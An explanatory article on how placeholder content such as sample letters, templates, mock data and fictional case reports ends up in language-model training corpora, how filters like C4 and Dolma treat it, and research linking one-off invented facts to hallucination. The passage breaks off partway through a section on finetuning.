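# How language models can tell placeholder and example content from factual records

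## Placeholder content and how language models meet it

Placeholder content is text that stands in for a real record, or illustrates one, without being one. Software manuals print lists of invented customers, stationery sites offer sample invoices, teachers write case studies of invented patients, and web designers fill empty pages with garbled Latin. This text appears on the web alongside factual records, which are texts that somebody offers as true reports about real people, things or events. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of web text, and many also fetch web pages while they answer. A model that confuses the two may present an invented firm, debt or disease to a user as real.

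### The forms it takes

Placeholder content ranges from text that is obviously a placeholder to text that gives no sign of being one. Filler text carries no message. Designers use *lorem ipsum*, a garbled passage of Cicero, to show where the words will go. A template is a document with slots to fill in, such as "[Your Name]". Mock data are realistically formatted values that programmers invent for tests and demonstrations. A specimen is a complete, realistic-looking example document. Fiction and hoaxes can also take the form of a record.

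The table shows the first four forms using one invented customer, Dora Hallworth. Her shelves and balance are also invented. Her email address uses example.com, a domain that *Reserved Top Level DNS Names* (Eastlake and Panitz, 1999) lists for use in examples.

| Form | The invented customer record | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Filler text | Lorem Ipsum, dolor@example.com, sit amet consectetur, 00/00/0000 | The words mean nothing |
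| Template | Dear [Customer name], thank you for your order of [item] on [date]. We have charged [amount] to your account and sent a receipt to [email address]. | The open slots |
| Mock data | id: 1001; name: Dora Hallworth; email: dora@example.com; joined: 2000-01-01; balance: 100.00 | The round values and the domain |
| Specimen | Dear Ms Hallworth, thank you for your order of two oak shelves on 6 March. We have charged £84.50 to your account and sent a receipt to dora@example.com. | Only the domain |

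Swap the domain for an ordinary one and the specimen is a letter that any furniture shop might have sent.

Fiction and hoaxes in record form often lack even that clue. *Appletons' Cyclopædia of American Biography*, published between 1887 and 1889, included dozens of biographies of people who never existed, and readers trusted it for decades. Editors of dictionaries and maps have planted false entries as copyright traps to expose rivals who copy them. Argleton, a settlement that Google Maps once showed in empty fields in Lancashire, was either such a trap or a mistake. Other websites then placed local businesses there and reported its weather.

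Machine-learning researchers have revived the trap for training data. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) describes planting made-up facts in documents written like news articles, Wikipedia entries, blogs and forum posts. One is about an Argentine dish of pheasant, okra and papaya nectar. A model that can reproduce these details has probably been trained on the planted documents.

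### What a reader goes by, and what copying removes

People seldom judge a record from its text alone. They notice that the page offers invoice templates, that the caption is "sample", that the menu above is headed "Documentation", or that the customer is called Ann Example. Any such cue to where a text came from and why its author wrote it is a provenance signal. When somebody copies the record out, they keep the signals inside it, such as an odd name, an unfilled slot or an example.com address, but lose the surrounding page, caption and menu.

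People were copying sample data into real records long before the web. In 1938 a wallet maker in Lockport, New York, put a sample Social Security card in each wallet to show how well it fitted, using the real number of an executive's secretary, Hilda Whitcher. The card was half the normal size and printed all in red, with the word "specimen" across its face. According to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Cards Issued by Woolworth*, over 40,000 people reported the number as their own over the years. In 1943, 5,755 people were using it, and in 1977 a dozen still were. They had copied the digits onto their employers' forms without the red ink or the word "specimen" that marked the card as a sample.

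The agency's predecessor made a similar mistake when it printed a made-up number on the cover of a 1940 pamphlet. In 1962 a woman in Provo, Utah, showed the pamphlet to prove that the number was hers. The Social Security Administration's *Purse Numbers Pose Problem* reports a dozen or more such pocketbook and specimen numbers. These people had the label in front of them, so a clear label does not guarantee a correct reading either.

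Programs that gather web text copy in much the same way. An extractor takes a page's HTML, the code a browser uses to display it, keeps the "main content" and discards the rest as "boilerplate". MinerU-HTML, the extractor in *AICC* (2025), first deletes whole page elements, such as headers and asides. A small language model then labels each remaining block as content or boilerplate, and the program removes the boilerplate.

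Other extractors define boilerplate in similar ways. The grading instructions in *ReScraper* (2026) count menus, footers, cookie notices and lists of tags as boilerplate, and lower the score of an extraction that keeps them. In a prompt from *Semantic Outlier Removal with Embedding Models and LLMs* (2025), clutter includes the "Home > Category > Subcategory" trail at the top of a page and image captions that seem irrelevant, such as photo credits.

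It makes sense to remove boilerplate such as cookie notices from training data. But an extraction program can also remove a footer line saying that every company on the site is fictitious, because the line looks much like boilerplate. It is hard to guess how many warnings are lost this way. *Dripper* (2025) points out another risk, which is that a generative model used for extraction may add content that was never on the page. Corpus filters, which discard whole documents, work only from the text the extractor leaves.

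Some fictional examples are published without a label. Since 2000, *Paediatrics & Child Health*, the journal of the Canadian Paediatric Society, had run short teaching columns that opened with a patient's case. In early 2026 it corrected 138 of them to say that the cases were fictional, according to Retraction Watch's *A medical journal says the case reports it has published* (2026). By 2015 the journal was asking for a "fictional case" in its instructions to authors, but the word never appeared in the articles. A statistics blog post, also titled *A medical journal says the case reports it has published* (2026), noted that the word was also missing from the copies on PubMed Central, a public archive of medical papers.

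Doctors believed the invented patients were real. The Investigative Journalism Bureau's *‘Deeply troubling’* found at least 117 citations of the columns in peer-reviewed publications, and at least 2,194 citations of those publications. The larger figure shows how far the columns could have spread, since a paper that cites one of those publications may have used nothing from the invented case. In the Canadian Paediatric Society's *Separating fact from fiction* (2026), the journal and its partners apologised and called it "understandable" that readers assumed the cases were real. A scraper that worked perfectly would still have collected these columns as case reports.

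### How a model learns and how it answers

A language model basically predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Language Models* (2023), a tutorial for newcomers, compares this to filling in a blank. If a sentence says the Second Continental Congress signed the Declaration of Independence in the year ____, a good model supplies "1776". To write an answer, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

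Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model practises this on an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers after each batch of predictions. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) give the quantity that pretraining tries to make small. For a model q and texts x₁x₂…xₙ from the training data, it is the average of

−log q(x₁) − log q(x₂ | x₁) − … − log q(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁).

Each term is the penalty for one token, given the tokens before it. Suppose the model gives "you" a probability of one half after "thank"; the penalty is about 0.7. If it gives "Hallworth" a probability of one in a thousand after "Dear Ms", the penalty is about 6.9. Training lowers both penalties, so after enough copies of the sample letter the model assigns a high probability to Ms Hallworth and her oak shelves, as it would for a real customer. The formula has no term for whether she exists. OpenAI's *Why language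 models hallucinate* (2025) notes that training text in general carries no "true/false" labels.

Finetuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Developers use it to turn a model that continues documents into one that answers questions and follows instructions. After training, the model responds to a prompt, which is all the text it is given: the developer's instructions, the user's question and any accompanying documents. With retrieval, a search program fetches web pages and adds their text to the prompt. The model can then use facts it never learned in training, but it can also encounter a sample invoice it has never seen.

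A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, one of the company's researchers, and got three different titles, all wrong. Placeholder content cannot explain all such errors. The research paper behind OpenAI's article, also called *Why language models hallucinate*, argues that a model would make errors even if its training text contained none, partly because arbitrary facts that rarely come up, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern that a model could learn. The paper extends the analysis to models that search and retrieve.

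### Three different failures

Placeholder content can lead a model to a false statement by three routes, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

*Learning a specimen as fact* happens in training. The model is trained on text that includes the Hallworth letter and internalises it, meaning that it treats the letter's content as true when answering later questions. Months later, it answers a user by stating that Dora Hallworth buys oak furniture. Neither the user nor the model can see the letter by then, so any cues on the page that it was a specimen can help only if the model learned them along with the letter.

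*Reading a specimen as fact* happens when the model fetches a page, or the user pastes one into the prompt, and the model reports its invented content as real. The model may have learned nothing false in training. Chatbot answers about the invented disease bixonimania are an example.

The common check of comparing a model's answer with its source does not catch this failure. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, divides hallucinations into those of factuality, where the output conflicts with what is known about the world, and those of faithfulness, where it departs from the text the model was given. A model that repeats a specimen accurately is faithful, because its answer matches the source.

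A model can *present its own invented example as fact* even when it hasn't been given any placeholder content. Suppose a user asks for a report on customer complaints, and the model has no complaints to work from, so it makes some up. Whether that is a fault depends on what the user knows. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, applies its honesty norms to sincere assertions, in which the model puts a claim forward as true. It exempts performative assertions, which both sides know don't directly express the speaker's own views. Invented complaints are performative in a demonstration the user asked for, but they are a hallucination in a report the user believes is based on data.

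### Why a sample invoice is not a lie

A sample invoice asserts nothing about its customer, so fact-checking it misses the problem. In *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, the philosopher John Searle (1975) says that people who assert something commit themselves to its truth, must be able to give evidence or reasons for it, and must believe it. These conditions apply to a shop that bills a real customer, but not to a stationery site that posts the Hallworth letter with no intent to deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion gives a simpler example, in which someone speaks a line of verse about the curfew tolling, just for its sound, without asserting that the curfew is tolling.

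Searle determines what an author is committed to by asking what would count as a mistake. If no Dora Hallworth exists, the stationery site has made no mistake. If a sample invoice adds up wrongly or shows a tax rate that no country charges, whoever wrote it has probably made one. One document can therefore contain both invented details and claims its author is committed to, much as the Sherlock Holmes stories put an invented detective in the real London.

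Searle concludes that no property of the words marks a text as fiction, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to sort web text automatically. A novelist can write the same sentences as a reporter, and the author's intention determines whether they are fiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) agrees that the words don't settle the question, because any feature of style that seems to separate fiction from fact, such as footnotes, is imitated by some work on the other side. But it questions Searle's view that fiction is pretended assertion, since people also pretend when they mimic someone or speak ironically. Many philosophers now look to readers instead. Kendall Walton, for example, holds that a text is fiction if its function is to serve as a prop in a game of make-believe. Specimens such as sample invoices are rarely used for make-believe, but they too can be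 defined by their function. A sample letter exists to show what a letter looks like, and readers can recognize that purpose from provenance signals.

An ordinary fact-check tests whether a statement is true, which is the wrong test for the Hallworth letter. If the checker finds no such customer and removes the letter as false, the model loses a good example of how shops write to people. Even if the checker finds a real Dora Hallworth who once bought two shelves, the letter is still not a record of her purchase, just as a historical novel is still a novel when its invented details turn out to match what happened.

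Unlike placeholder content, hoaxes are meant to be believed, so it is right to check them against the facts. It is also right to check the general lessons that an invented example teaches. One of the Canadian columns, "Baby boy blue", described an infant with signs of opioid exposure from the milk of a mother who was taking codeine. The infant was invented, but the column taught a real medical claim. The Toronto pharmacologist David Juurlink, who has spent over a decade examining that claim, says it is wrong. *A medical journal says the case reports it has published* adds that an author can shape an invented case to fit the lesson, whereas a real case is constrained by what happened.

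Often only the author can say whether a given patient was invented. When the journal put its notice on all 138 columns at once, one contributor, Farah Abdulsatar of Western University, told the Investigative Journalism Bureau that her examples were real.

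## What web-text filters catch and what they let through

People who assemble training text handle billions of web pages, so they cannot ask each page's author whether a patient or customer was invented. Instead they use filters, which are simple rules that a program can apply to the text alone. A few of these rules are meant to remove placeholder content, but they catch only its crudest forms and miss almost all realistic examples. Other rules, written for other purposes, delete the cues that would have shown that the content was only an example.

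### C4's two rules

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a new crawl of the web about once a month. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) reports that by 2019 each crawl yielded about 20 terabytes of extracted text, most of it menus, error messages and other unwanted text. The researchers cleaned the April 2019 crawl to train a Google model called T5, and named the result the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4. They listed offensive language, source code and "placeholder text" among the kinds of text unlikely to help with T5's tasks.

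Two of their rules matter most here. One removes pages that contain the phrase "lorem ipsum", and the other removes pages that contain a curly bracket. The second rule was meant for stray computer code, because curly brackets are common in code and rare in other writing. It also catches templates, because many mail-merge and web systems use curly brackets to mark their slots, as in "Dear {customer_name}".

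Both rules remove the whole page, according to the original description of C4, although lecture slides from Princeton University list the curly bracket among the reasons for removing a line. C4 removes single lines that have fewer than three words, mention Javascript, or don't end in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. It also discards any page with fewer than five sentences.

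The order of C4's filters also matters. Its code applies the punctuation and three-word rules first, so it removes any line that fails either one before checking for a bracket or "lorem ipsum". If a half-finished page has "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet" as a heading, with no full stop, C4 drops the heading and can keep the rest of the page.

### Sending invented pages through C4

A stationery site might post the Hallworth letter from the previous section, lengthened to five sentences, under the heading "Sample letter". The customer, order and delivery are all invented.

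> Dear Ms Hallworth, thank you for your order of two oak shelves on 6 March.
> We have charged £84.50 to your account and sent a receipt to dora@example.com.
> The shelves will arrive within ten working days.
> Our driver will telephone an hour before delivery.
> Please keep this letter for your records.

C4 keeps the letter because every line of it has at least three words and ends in a full stop, and its five sentences just meet the minimum. The heading has two words and no full stop, so C4 deletes it. The corpus then contains a letter to a customer, and only the domain in the email address shows that it is a sample.

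The table shows what happens to this letter and to some other invented pages.

| Invented page | What C4's rules do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Filler: "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet, consectetur adipiscing elit." | The phrase removes the page | Removed |
| Template: "Dear {customer_name}, thank you for your order of {item}." | The curly bracket removes the page | Removed |
| The same template with square brackets, in five or more sentences | No rule applies | Kept |
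| Specimen invoice set out as a table of items and totals | The rows have no end punctuation, so too few sentences remain | Removed |
| Specimen letter, as above | The heading goes and the letter stays | Kept, without its label |
| Made-up biography: "Dora Hallworth studied the mosses of the Pennines for forty years." and five more sentences | No rule applies | Kept |

C4's filters in effect select for complete sentences, so they remove an invoice in table form whether it is a specimen or a real one. They let through a made-up biography as easily as a true one if it is written in complete sentences.

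The line rules are especially likely to remove labels, because typical ones such as "Specimen", "Example 3" and "Fictional case study" don't end in a full stop. A warning written as a sentence, such as "All companies on this site are fictitious.", is more likely to be kept, unless the extractor has already removed it with the footer.

### What later corpora changed

Later dataset builders adopted only some of C4's filters. For mC4, a version of the corpus in 101 languages, *mT5* (Xue, Constant and colleagues, 2020) describes rules on language, duplicate lines and bad words, and a requirement that each page have at least three lines of 200 characters or more. It mentions no rule about "lorem ipsum" or curly brackets. The short Hallworth letter would fail the length test, but a made-up biography in three long paragraphs would pass. Three long paragraphs of filler might also pass if the language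 detector identified them as Latin with enough confidence.

Futeral, Zebaze and colleagues (2024) kept both of C4's tests when they built *mOSCAR*, a corpus of web text and images in 163 languages, but applied them to smaller pieces of text. A match removes only one block, such as a paragraph or a heading, so a template page loses the paragraphs with curly-bracket slots and can keep the ones around them. The researchers also dropped blocks in which more than 30% of the characters are digits, and blocks with more than one date. These rules would remove a good deal of mock data, but they would also remove a sentence that gives both an order date and a payment date, whether the order was real or invented.

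*Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-trillion-token English corpus of the same name from the Allen Institute for AI. To filter its web pages, the team kept only C4's rule about end punctuation and combined it with rules from Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, about matters such as length and repetition. The Hallworth letter, at 51 words, just meets Gopher's minimum of 50.

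Their evidence for this choice came from a series of small models, with 1.2 billion parameters each, trained on text filtered in different ways. The punctuation rule alone gave better results than C4's full set of rules. But the tests covered areas such as common sense, reading comprehension and school science. A model that had learned the Hallworth letter as fact would have scored just as well, so the experiment cannot show whether C4's placeholder rules made models any more truthful.

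NVIDIA's data-preparation software still includes a filter adapted from C4, according to the documentation page *stages.text.filters.heuristic_filter*. The filter discards a document if more than 40% of its paragraphs contain phrases like "terms of use" or "privacy policy".

Removing duplicates probably affects more example documents than any rule about placeholders. C4 keeps only one copy of any repeated three-sentence passage, so a sample letter copied word for word on fifty sites is reduced to one copy. If each site changes the customer's name and the date, more of the letter remains.

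Warnings repeat more often than the samples they label, however. A site may print hundreds of different sample letters with the same disclaimer under each. The first stage of Dolma's web processing removes very common paragraphs, about 70% of all paragraphs, most of them headers and navigation. A later stage removes exact repeats of the remaining paragraphs. Both stages would tend to delete the disclaimer and keep the letters. The same could happen on the web to the correction to the Canadian teaching columns. If its wording is identical each time, this kind of processing keeps at most one copy and leaves the other columns without it.

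### Example addresses and personal data

Corpus builders also search for personal data, because models can repeat it. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) gave a model the text that came before 483 real email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in its training data. The model reproduced 13.6% of them exactly.

Most searches use regular expressions, which are patterns of characters. A simple pattern for an email address is some letters, an @ sign, more letters, a dot and an ending. Both the placeholder dora@example.com and real people's addresses fit this pattern, so a match doesn't show whether anyone uses the address. Detectors based on language models can use more context, but Soldaini and colleagues found them impractical for a corpus the size of Dolma.

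Dolma's web-text filter removes pages with more than five matches. On other pages, it replaces each match with a special token. The Hallworth letter has one match, so it stays, but the filter replaces dora@example.com, the last sign that the letter was an example.

The limit of five is just as crude for mock data. If a page of a software manual lists five invented customers with example.com addresses, the filter only masks the addresses, but a sixth customer would make it remove the whole page, as it would a staff directory. These cases are rare in Dolma, since masking affected 0.02% of documents and removal 0.001%.

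Masking also makes real records look more like templates. Futeral and colleagues replace email addresses, phone numbers, credit card numbers, IP addresses and passport numbers with placeholder strings. The resulting training data includes real letters with what look like unfilled slots, so an unfilled slot is weaker evidence that a document is only a template.

False alarms are common. Futeral and colleagues also scanned their corpus for API keys, the passwords that programs use to talk to each other, and got about 200,000 matches. They checked 1,000 by hand and found only two that might have been keys, but they removed all 200,000 blocks of text.

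Subramani and colleagues add rules that go beyond the format. Their detectors discard well-known dummy numbers such as 123-456-7890. For phone numbers, they also check the area code and the next three digits against the North American numbering plan. For both phone numbers and IP addresses, they check the surrounding text for signs that the digits are a part number or an ISBN. Some errors still get through. For example, 2147483647, the largest value that a common type of computer variable can hold, can pass as a phone number because it begins with the area code for Dallas.

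A well-chosen example phone number is harder to recognise than 123-456-7890. The number 202-555-0143 has a real Washington area code and the right number of digits, but it comes from a block set aside for fiction. A detector can reject it only if its rules include that block, just as it needs a rule for example.com. A list of reserved identifiers catches examples that use them, but not an invented customer with an ordinary-looking address.

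If a privacy detector discards dummy numbers, a curator who masks only what it flags will hide real phone numbers and leave 123-456-7890 in the text. This protects privacy and also helps with provenance, because the dummy number remains as a cue that the record is an example. Dolma's simpler method masks both real and dummy numbers.

### How common is it?

The available figures measure things that overlap with placeholder content, and none of them is a count of specimens.

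*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that cleaning reduced C4's source crawl from 1.1 billion English documents to 365 million. That reduction combines the effects of every filter and the removal of duplicates, so it can't be used to estimate how much of the crawl was filler or templates.

Subramani and colleagues ran their personal-data detectors on the Pile, an open corpus of 383 billion tokens drawn from 22 collections. They checked 250 matches of each type by hand, then multiplied the share that were real by the total number of matches to estimate how many were real overall.

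| Type | Matches in the Pile | Expected real items | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16.4 million | 12.6 million | 77% |
| IP addresses | 7.8 million | 4.4 million | 57% |
| Phone numbers | 1.28 million | 0.28 million | 22% |
| Phone numbers with +1 | 172,000 | 29,000 | 17% |

The 78% figure for phone numbers in the Pile does not measure the share that are placeholders, because many of the false matches are long numbers of other kinds and the detectors had already discarded the most obvious dummies. Manual checks could also miss some placeholders, since a person may mistake a convincing invented address for a real one.

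Figures for the amount of fiction are available for books but not for the web. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, cite the journalist Alex Reisner's finding that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model were fiction. In Dolma, 56,000 books from Project Gutenberg, not all of them novels, supply about 0.2% of the tokens, and web pages supply about 81%. Dolma's inventory sorts text by source and has no separate entry for the stories, sample letters and worked examples on those pages.

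A classifier that labels pages by format or register (the kind of writing, such as a news report, a tutorial or a short story) could fill part of this gap. It could show how much of a corpus is made up of tutorials, which often contain invented examples, or of openly labelled stories. It would be worse at identifying specimens, because a specimen invoice has the same format as a real one and a well-written teaching case has the register of a case report.

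The hand-checking method could also work for specimens. Researchers could draw a random sample of record-like documents from a corpus, go back to the original web pages and decide how many were examples. This would take much longer than checking phone numbers and would miss unlabelled examples, such as the Canadian columns before their correction.

### What stricter filtering would cost

A filter that removed every page containing words such as "sample", "fictional" or "for illustration only" would discard labelled specimens and keep unlabelled ones. For example, it would discard a corrected Canadian column but keep any copy that lacked the correction. It would also discard pages that expose hoaxes or explain what *lorem ipsum* means.

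Raffel and colleagues used a list of banned words to remove offensive pages from C4, but Dodge and colleagues found that it disproportionately removed documents in African American English and documents that discuss LGBTQ+ identities. A single word is weak evidence of why somebody used it. Banning "sample" to remove placeholder text would cause the same kind of error, since the word also appears in geology papers, music reviews and reports of blood tests.

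Much placeholder content is also useful. Tutorials use invented customers because concrete cases are easier to follow, and a model can learn from the same examples how to query a database or word a reminder. C4's builders could drop pages with curly brackets because they were interested in tasks like translation and summarising. Code is now a main use of language models, and Dolma includes 411 billion tokens of it from GitHub, about 13% of the corpus. Soldaini and colleagues filter out data-heavy formats such as JSON and CSV, as well as other files that are mostly data or that a program generated from a template, but mock customers written into an ordinary test program can remain.

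Fiction is harder to give up. Roland and So report that engineers commonly believe novels cover almost every kind of social situation. To see what novels add, they compared two versions of BERT, a 2018 Google language model, one trained on Wikipedia alone and the other on Wikipedia and about 7,000 novels. They conclude that fiction mainly gives a model the capacity to produce plausible people who don't exist. A model needs that capacity to write a short story or run a practice interview, but it also uses it when it invents a source or a customer and presents them as real. BERT is tiny by current standards and fills in missing words instead of writing whole answers, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much fiction a modern model needs.

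Filtering also reduces the amount of training text. Soldaini and colleagues found that their filters for quality, harmful content and duplicates overlapped very little, so each one removed mostly text that the others had kept. A filter for placeholder and example content would probably do the same. Losing text doesn't always make a model worse. When they set their harmful-content filter to remove 29–35% of the text instead of 5.5–7.3%, models generally did better on their tests. They chose the looser setting anyway because the stricter one would have left them with too few tokens.

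The trade-off is less favourable for specimens, because nobody can set a threshold on a quality that the text doesn't show. A filter strict enough to catch the Hallworth letter would also discard letters from real shops. A curator who knows that a page is a specimen can instead keep it and attach a source tag. Specimens that nobody has identified stay in the corpus, where their invented details can contribute to hallucination.

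## How invented records in training data feed hallucination

A model can memorise an invented record and repeat it as fact, but this is probably uncommon. A made-up customer typically appears on only a page or two, and models need far more repetitions than that to store a fact reliably. In large numbers, however, invented records can slow the learning of real facts and teach a model to answer confidently about people it has no information about.

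### Why models get one-off facts wrong

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, gave a statistical reason why models make errors even when their training text contains none. Their argument applies to arbitrary facts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday, but not to sums, which a model can work out from rules it has learned.

The argument uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much is missing from a sample. If many of the names in a sample appear only once, the sample has probably missed many others. Suppose ten training sentences each give someone's birthday. Four are about Ann, three are about Bob, and Cal, Dee and Eve have one each. Three of the ten sentences give a fact that appears only once, so Turing's estimate is that about 30% of further sentences like these would be about people who aren't in the sample.

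The argument also assumes that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because adjusting probabilities that are consistently too high or too low reduces the training penalty. A calibrated model would put roughly 30% of its probability on birthdays of people absent from its training data. Because the model has no evidence about those dates, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong for each person, nearly all of that 30% goes to false statements.

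OpenAI extended the result in 2025 to cover models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". In the extended version, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- err is the chance that the model gives a false answer to a question like those in training.
- N is the number of training examples, each of which is a question with its answer.
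- sr, the singleton rate, is the number of questions that appear exactly once with a real answer, divided by N.
- |E| is the number of plausible wrong answers to a question, which is 364 for a birthday. If it varies between questions, the smallest number counts.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the answers it rates as likely and the share of the training distribution that those answers make up.

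With only ten examples, the third term is about 15, so the bound rules nothing out. With 100 million birthday examples, 20% of them singletons, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, so a well-calibrated model gets at least 18% of such questions wrong. Kalai and Vempala's original version can't show this for birthdays because it subtracts 300 times the ratio of true facts to possible false ones, which is 0.82 here. OpenAI also proves that some calibrated models have error rates only slightly above the singleton rate, so the singleton rate is a fair estimate of the errors to expect, not only a minimum.

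The bound applies to models that have only been pretrained. Later training can make a model less calibrated and more truthful, for example by teaching it to say "I don't know". The bound also doesn't explain every kind of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala point out that the title of a research article usually appears in many places, such as CVs and indexes, so there is no statistical need for a model to make up references.

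In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film facts and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from zero to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about zero to about 50%. They also finetuned the language models T5 and GPT-2, in two sizes each, on invented biographies, and again found less hallucination when fewer facts appeared only once.

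Repeating a few examples also helped. When Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the biographies ten times late in training, the smaller T5 model hallucinated about 40% less. The repetition made the model overconfident about those biographies, so it produced them more often and made up fewer new ones. The GPT-2 models got worse with late repetition but improved with early repetition. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may become biased towards whatever its developers repeat. If developers repeated mock data, the model would presumably produce more mock customers.

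### When the one-off facts are invented

The bound assumes that all training examples are true. OpenAI discusses false training text separately, under the heading "Garbage in, Garbage out", and notes that models can reproduce its errors, but does not analyze this formally. Applying the bound to mock data is therefore an inference that the theorem does not prove.

Mock data probably raise the singleton rate. Programmers make up new customers for each manual, and if fifty sites adapt the same sample letter with their own names, the corpus gains up to fifty one-off customers. Suppose we add ten invented customers, each with a birthday, to the ten sentences about Ann, Bob and the others. Now 13 of the 20 sentences give one-off facts, and the estimate of what is missing rises from 30% to 65%. A calibrated model would put more probability on people who aren't in its training data, and would generate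 more false birthdays for them.

The effect on users depends on whether the model can tell invented records from real ones. If the invented customers all appear in database tutorials, a good model can learn to predict unfamiliar names in tutorials without changing its predictions for biographies. Making up a new customer for a tutorial is then not an error. Invented records that look exactly like real ones are a bigger problem, because the model has no basis for separating them.

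The error rate in the bound is an average over questions like those in the training text, but few users ask for the birthday of an invented customer in a software manual. Einstein's birthday appears so often in that text that adding more invented customers would hardly affect a model's answer about it. The risk is greater for little-known people and firms, whose real details may also appear only once.

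Deleting every one-off fact would remove those real details too, and it could make models worse at scientific discovery. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences. They checked the proposals against results too recent for the models to have seen. Models trained on more one-off facts made more correct discoveries.

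Discoveries and hallucinations are both absent from the training text. If half of the plausible new statements in a field are true, a model that generates them will produce, on average, one discovery for every hallucination. This only works in fields like chemistry, where known facts make some unseen statements more likely than others. Lists of random customers have no such pattern, so they are unlikely to yield discoveries in this way.

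### The junk-biography experiment

Invented records also take up training that could have gone to something else. The best measurement of this effect comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models similar to GPT-2 from scratch on nothing but computer-generated biographies. Each invented person had a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. A program turned these into six sentences with randomly chosen wording and order, so a person's biography was rarely the same twice.

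Allen-Zhu and Li call each appearance of a person's facts, in any wording, an exposure. They estimated how many bits of information a model had stored from how accurately it reproduced the facts. With no junk in the training text, the models stored about two bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures and about one bit after 100. (Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts.)

The researchers then added junk biographies, which had the same format as the useful ones but described people drawn from a pool of 100 million. The junk made up seven eighths of the training tokens, and the useful biographies made up the rest. The people in the junk came up so rarely that the models learned almost nothing about them. With 200,000 people in the useful biographies, for example, each person in the junk appeared fewer than two times on average.

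The table compares each result with the same baseline, which is 100 exposures and no junk.

| Junk (seven eighths of tokens) | Exposures of useful biographies | Useful facts stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | 100 | 20 times less |
| 100 million people | 300 | 3 times less |
| 100 million people | 600 | 1.5 times less |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | 1.3 times less |
| 1,000 people, repeated constantly | 100 | No change |
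| 100 million people, with a special token on useful text | 100 | 2 times less |
| 100 million people, with a special token on useful text | 300 | No change |

Even with ten times as many exposures, which took 80 times as much training as the baseline, the models did not quite make up for the junk. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 biographies did no harm, probably because a model soon learns them and then gains nothing more from them. When the junk covers 100 million people, almost every biography is new, so the model keeps adjusting its parameters to fit details that rarely recur.

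The special token marked the start of every useful biography. The models learned to give priority to the text that followed it without being told what it meant. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph, and research on URL conditioning (training with web addresses attached) has taken this idea further. Marking the junk instead also worked, but they thought this less practical because junk comes from so many different sites. Marking placeholder content might be more practical, since a curator can often recognise a site that publishes sample letters.

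Junk biographies are a good stand-in for mock data because they too consist of random values in a realistic format. But the useful biographies were also invented, so the training data contained no real people for the models to mix up with made-up ones. Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much the models learned, not how often their output was false. A model that hasn't learned a birthday may answer with a guess or with "I don't know". Seven eighths is also an extreme share of junk, and nobody has measured the share of mock data on the web.

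In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) later used a more realistic mixture, combining similar biographies with real web text. A model with 70 million parameters memorised almost none of the biographies when they made up a quarter of the mixture or less, and it began to improve steadily only above 30%. At 20%, it still learned almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. Larger models could learn from smaller shares.

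Gu and colleagues compare this to packing a knapsack. A model has limited capacity and does best by using it where it reduces the average penalty most, so facts that make up a small part of the corpus may not be worth storing. A model may therefore never store a single invented record such as Dora Hallworth's order, which is reassuring, but it may also fail to store rare facts about real people.

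Removing some facts from training data can help a model memorise the rest. Gu and colleagues found that models memorised more biographies when the researchers randomly dropped some and repeated the others more often. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites another 2026 result, in which pruning the training data helped models use their limited memory better. If curators could find mock data, it would be sensible to prune it first.

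### Finetuning on unfamiliar examples

Invented records may matter more in finetuning, where the datasets are much smaller and each example has more influence. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied finetuning examples that contain facts the model didn't learn in pretraining. They found that when the finetuned model is asked another question it can't answer, it tends to give the kind of answer that came with those examples.

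Their explanation starts from the fact that a model can't easily link an unfamiliar question to its answer. It can still lower its penalty by learning a single blind guess that works as well as possible for all the unfamiliar examples together:

blind guess = the distribution P that minimises the sum of L(P, sᵢ) over all unfamiliar examples i

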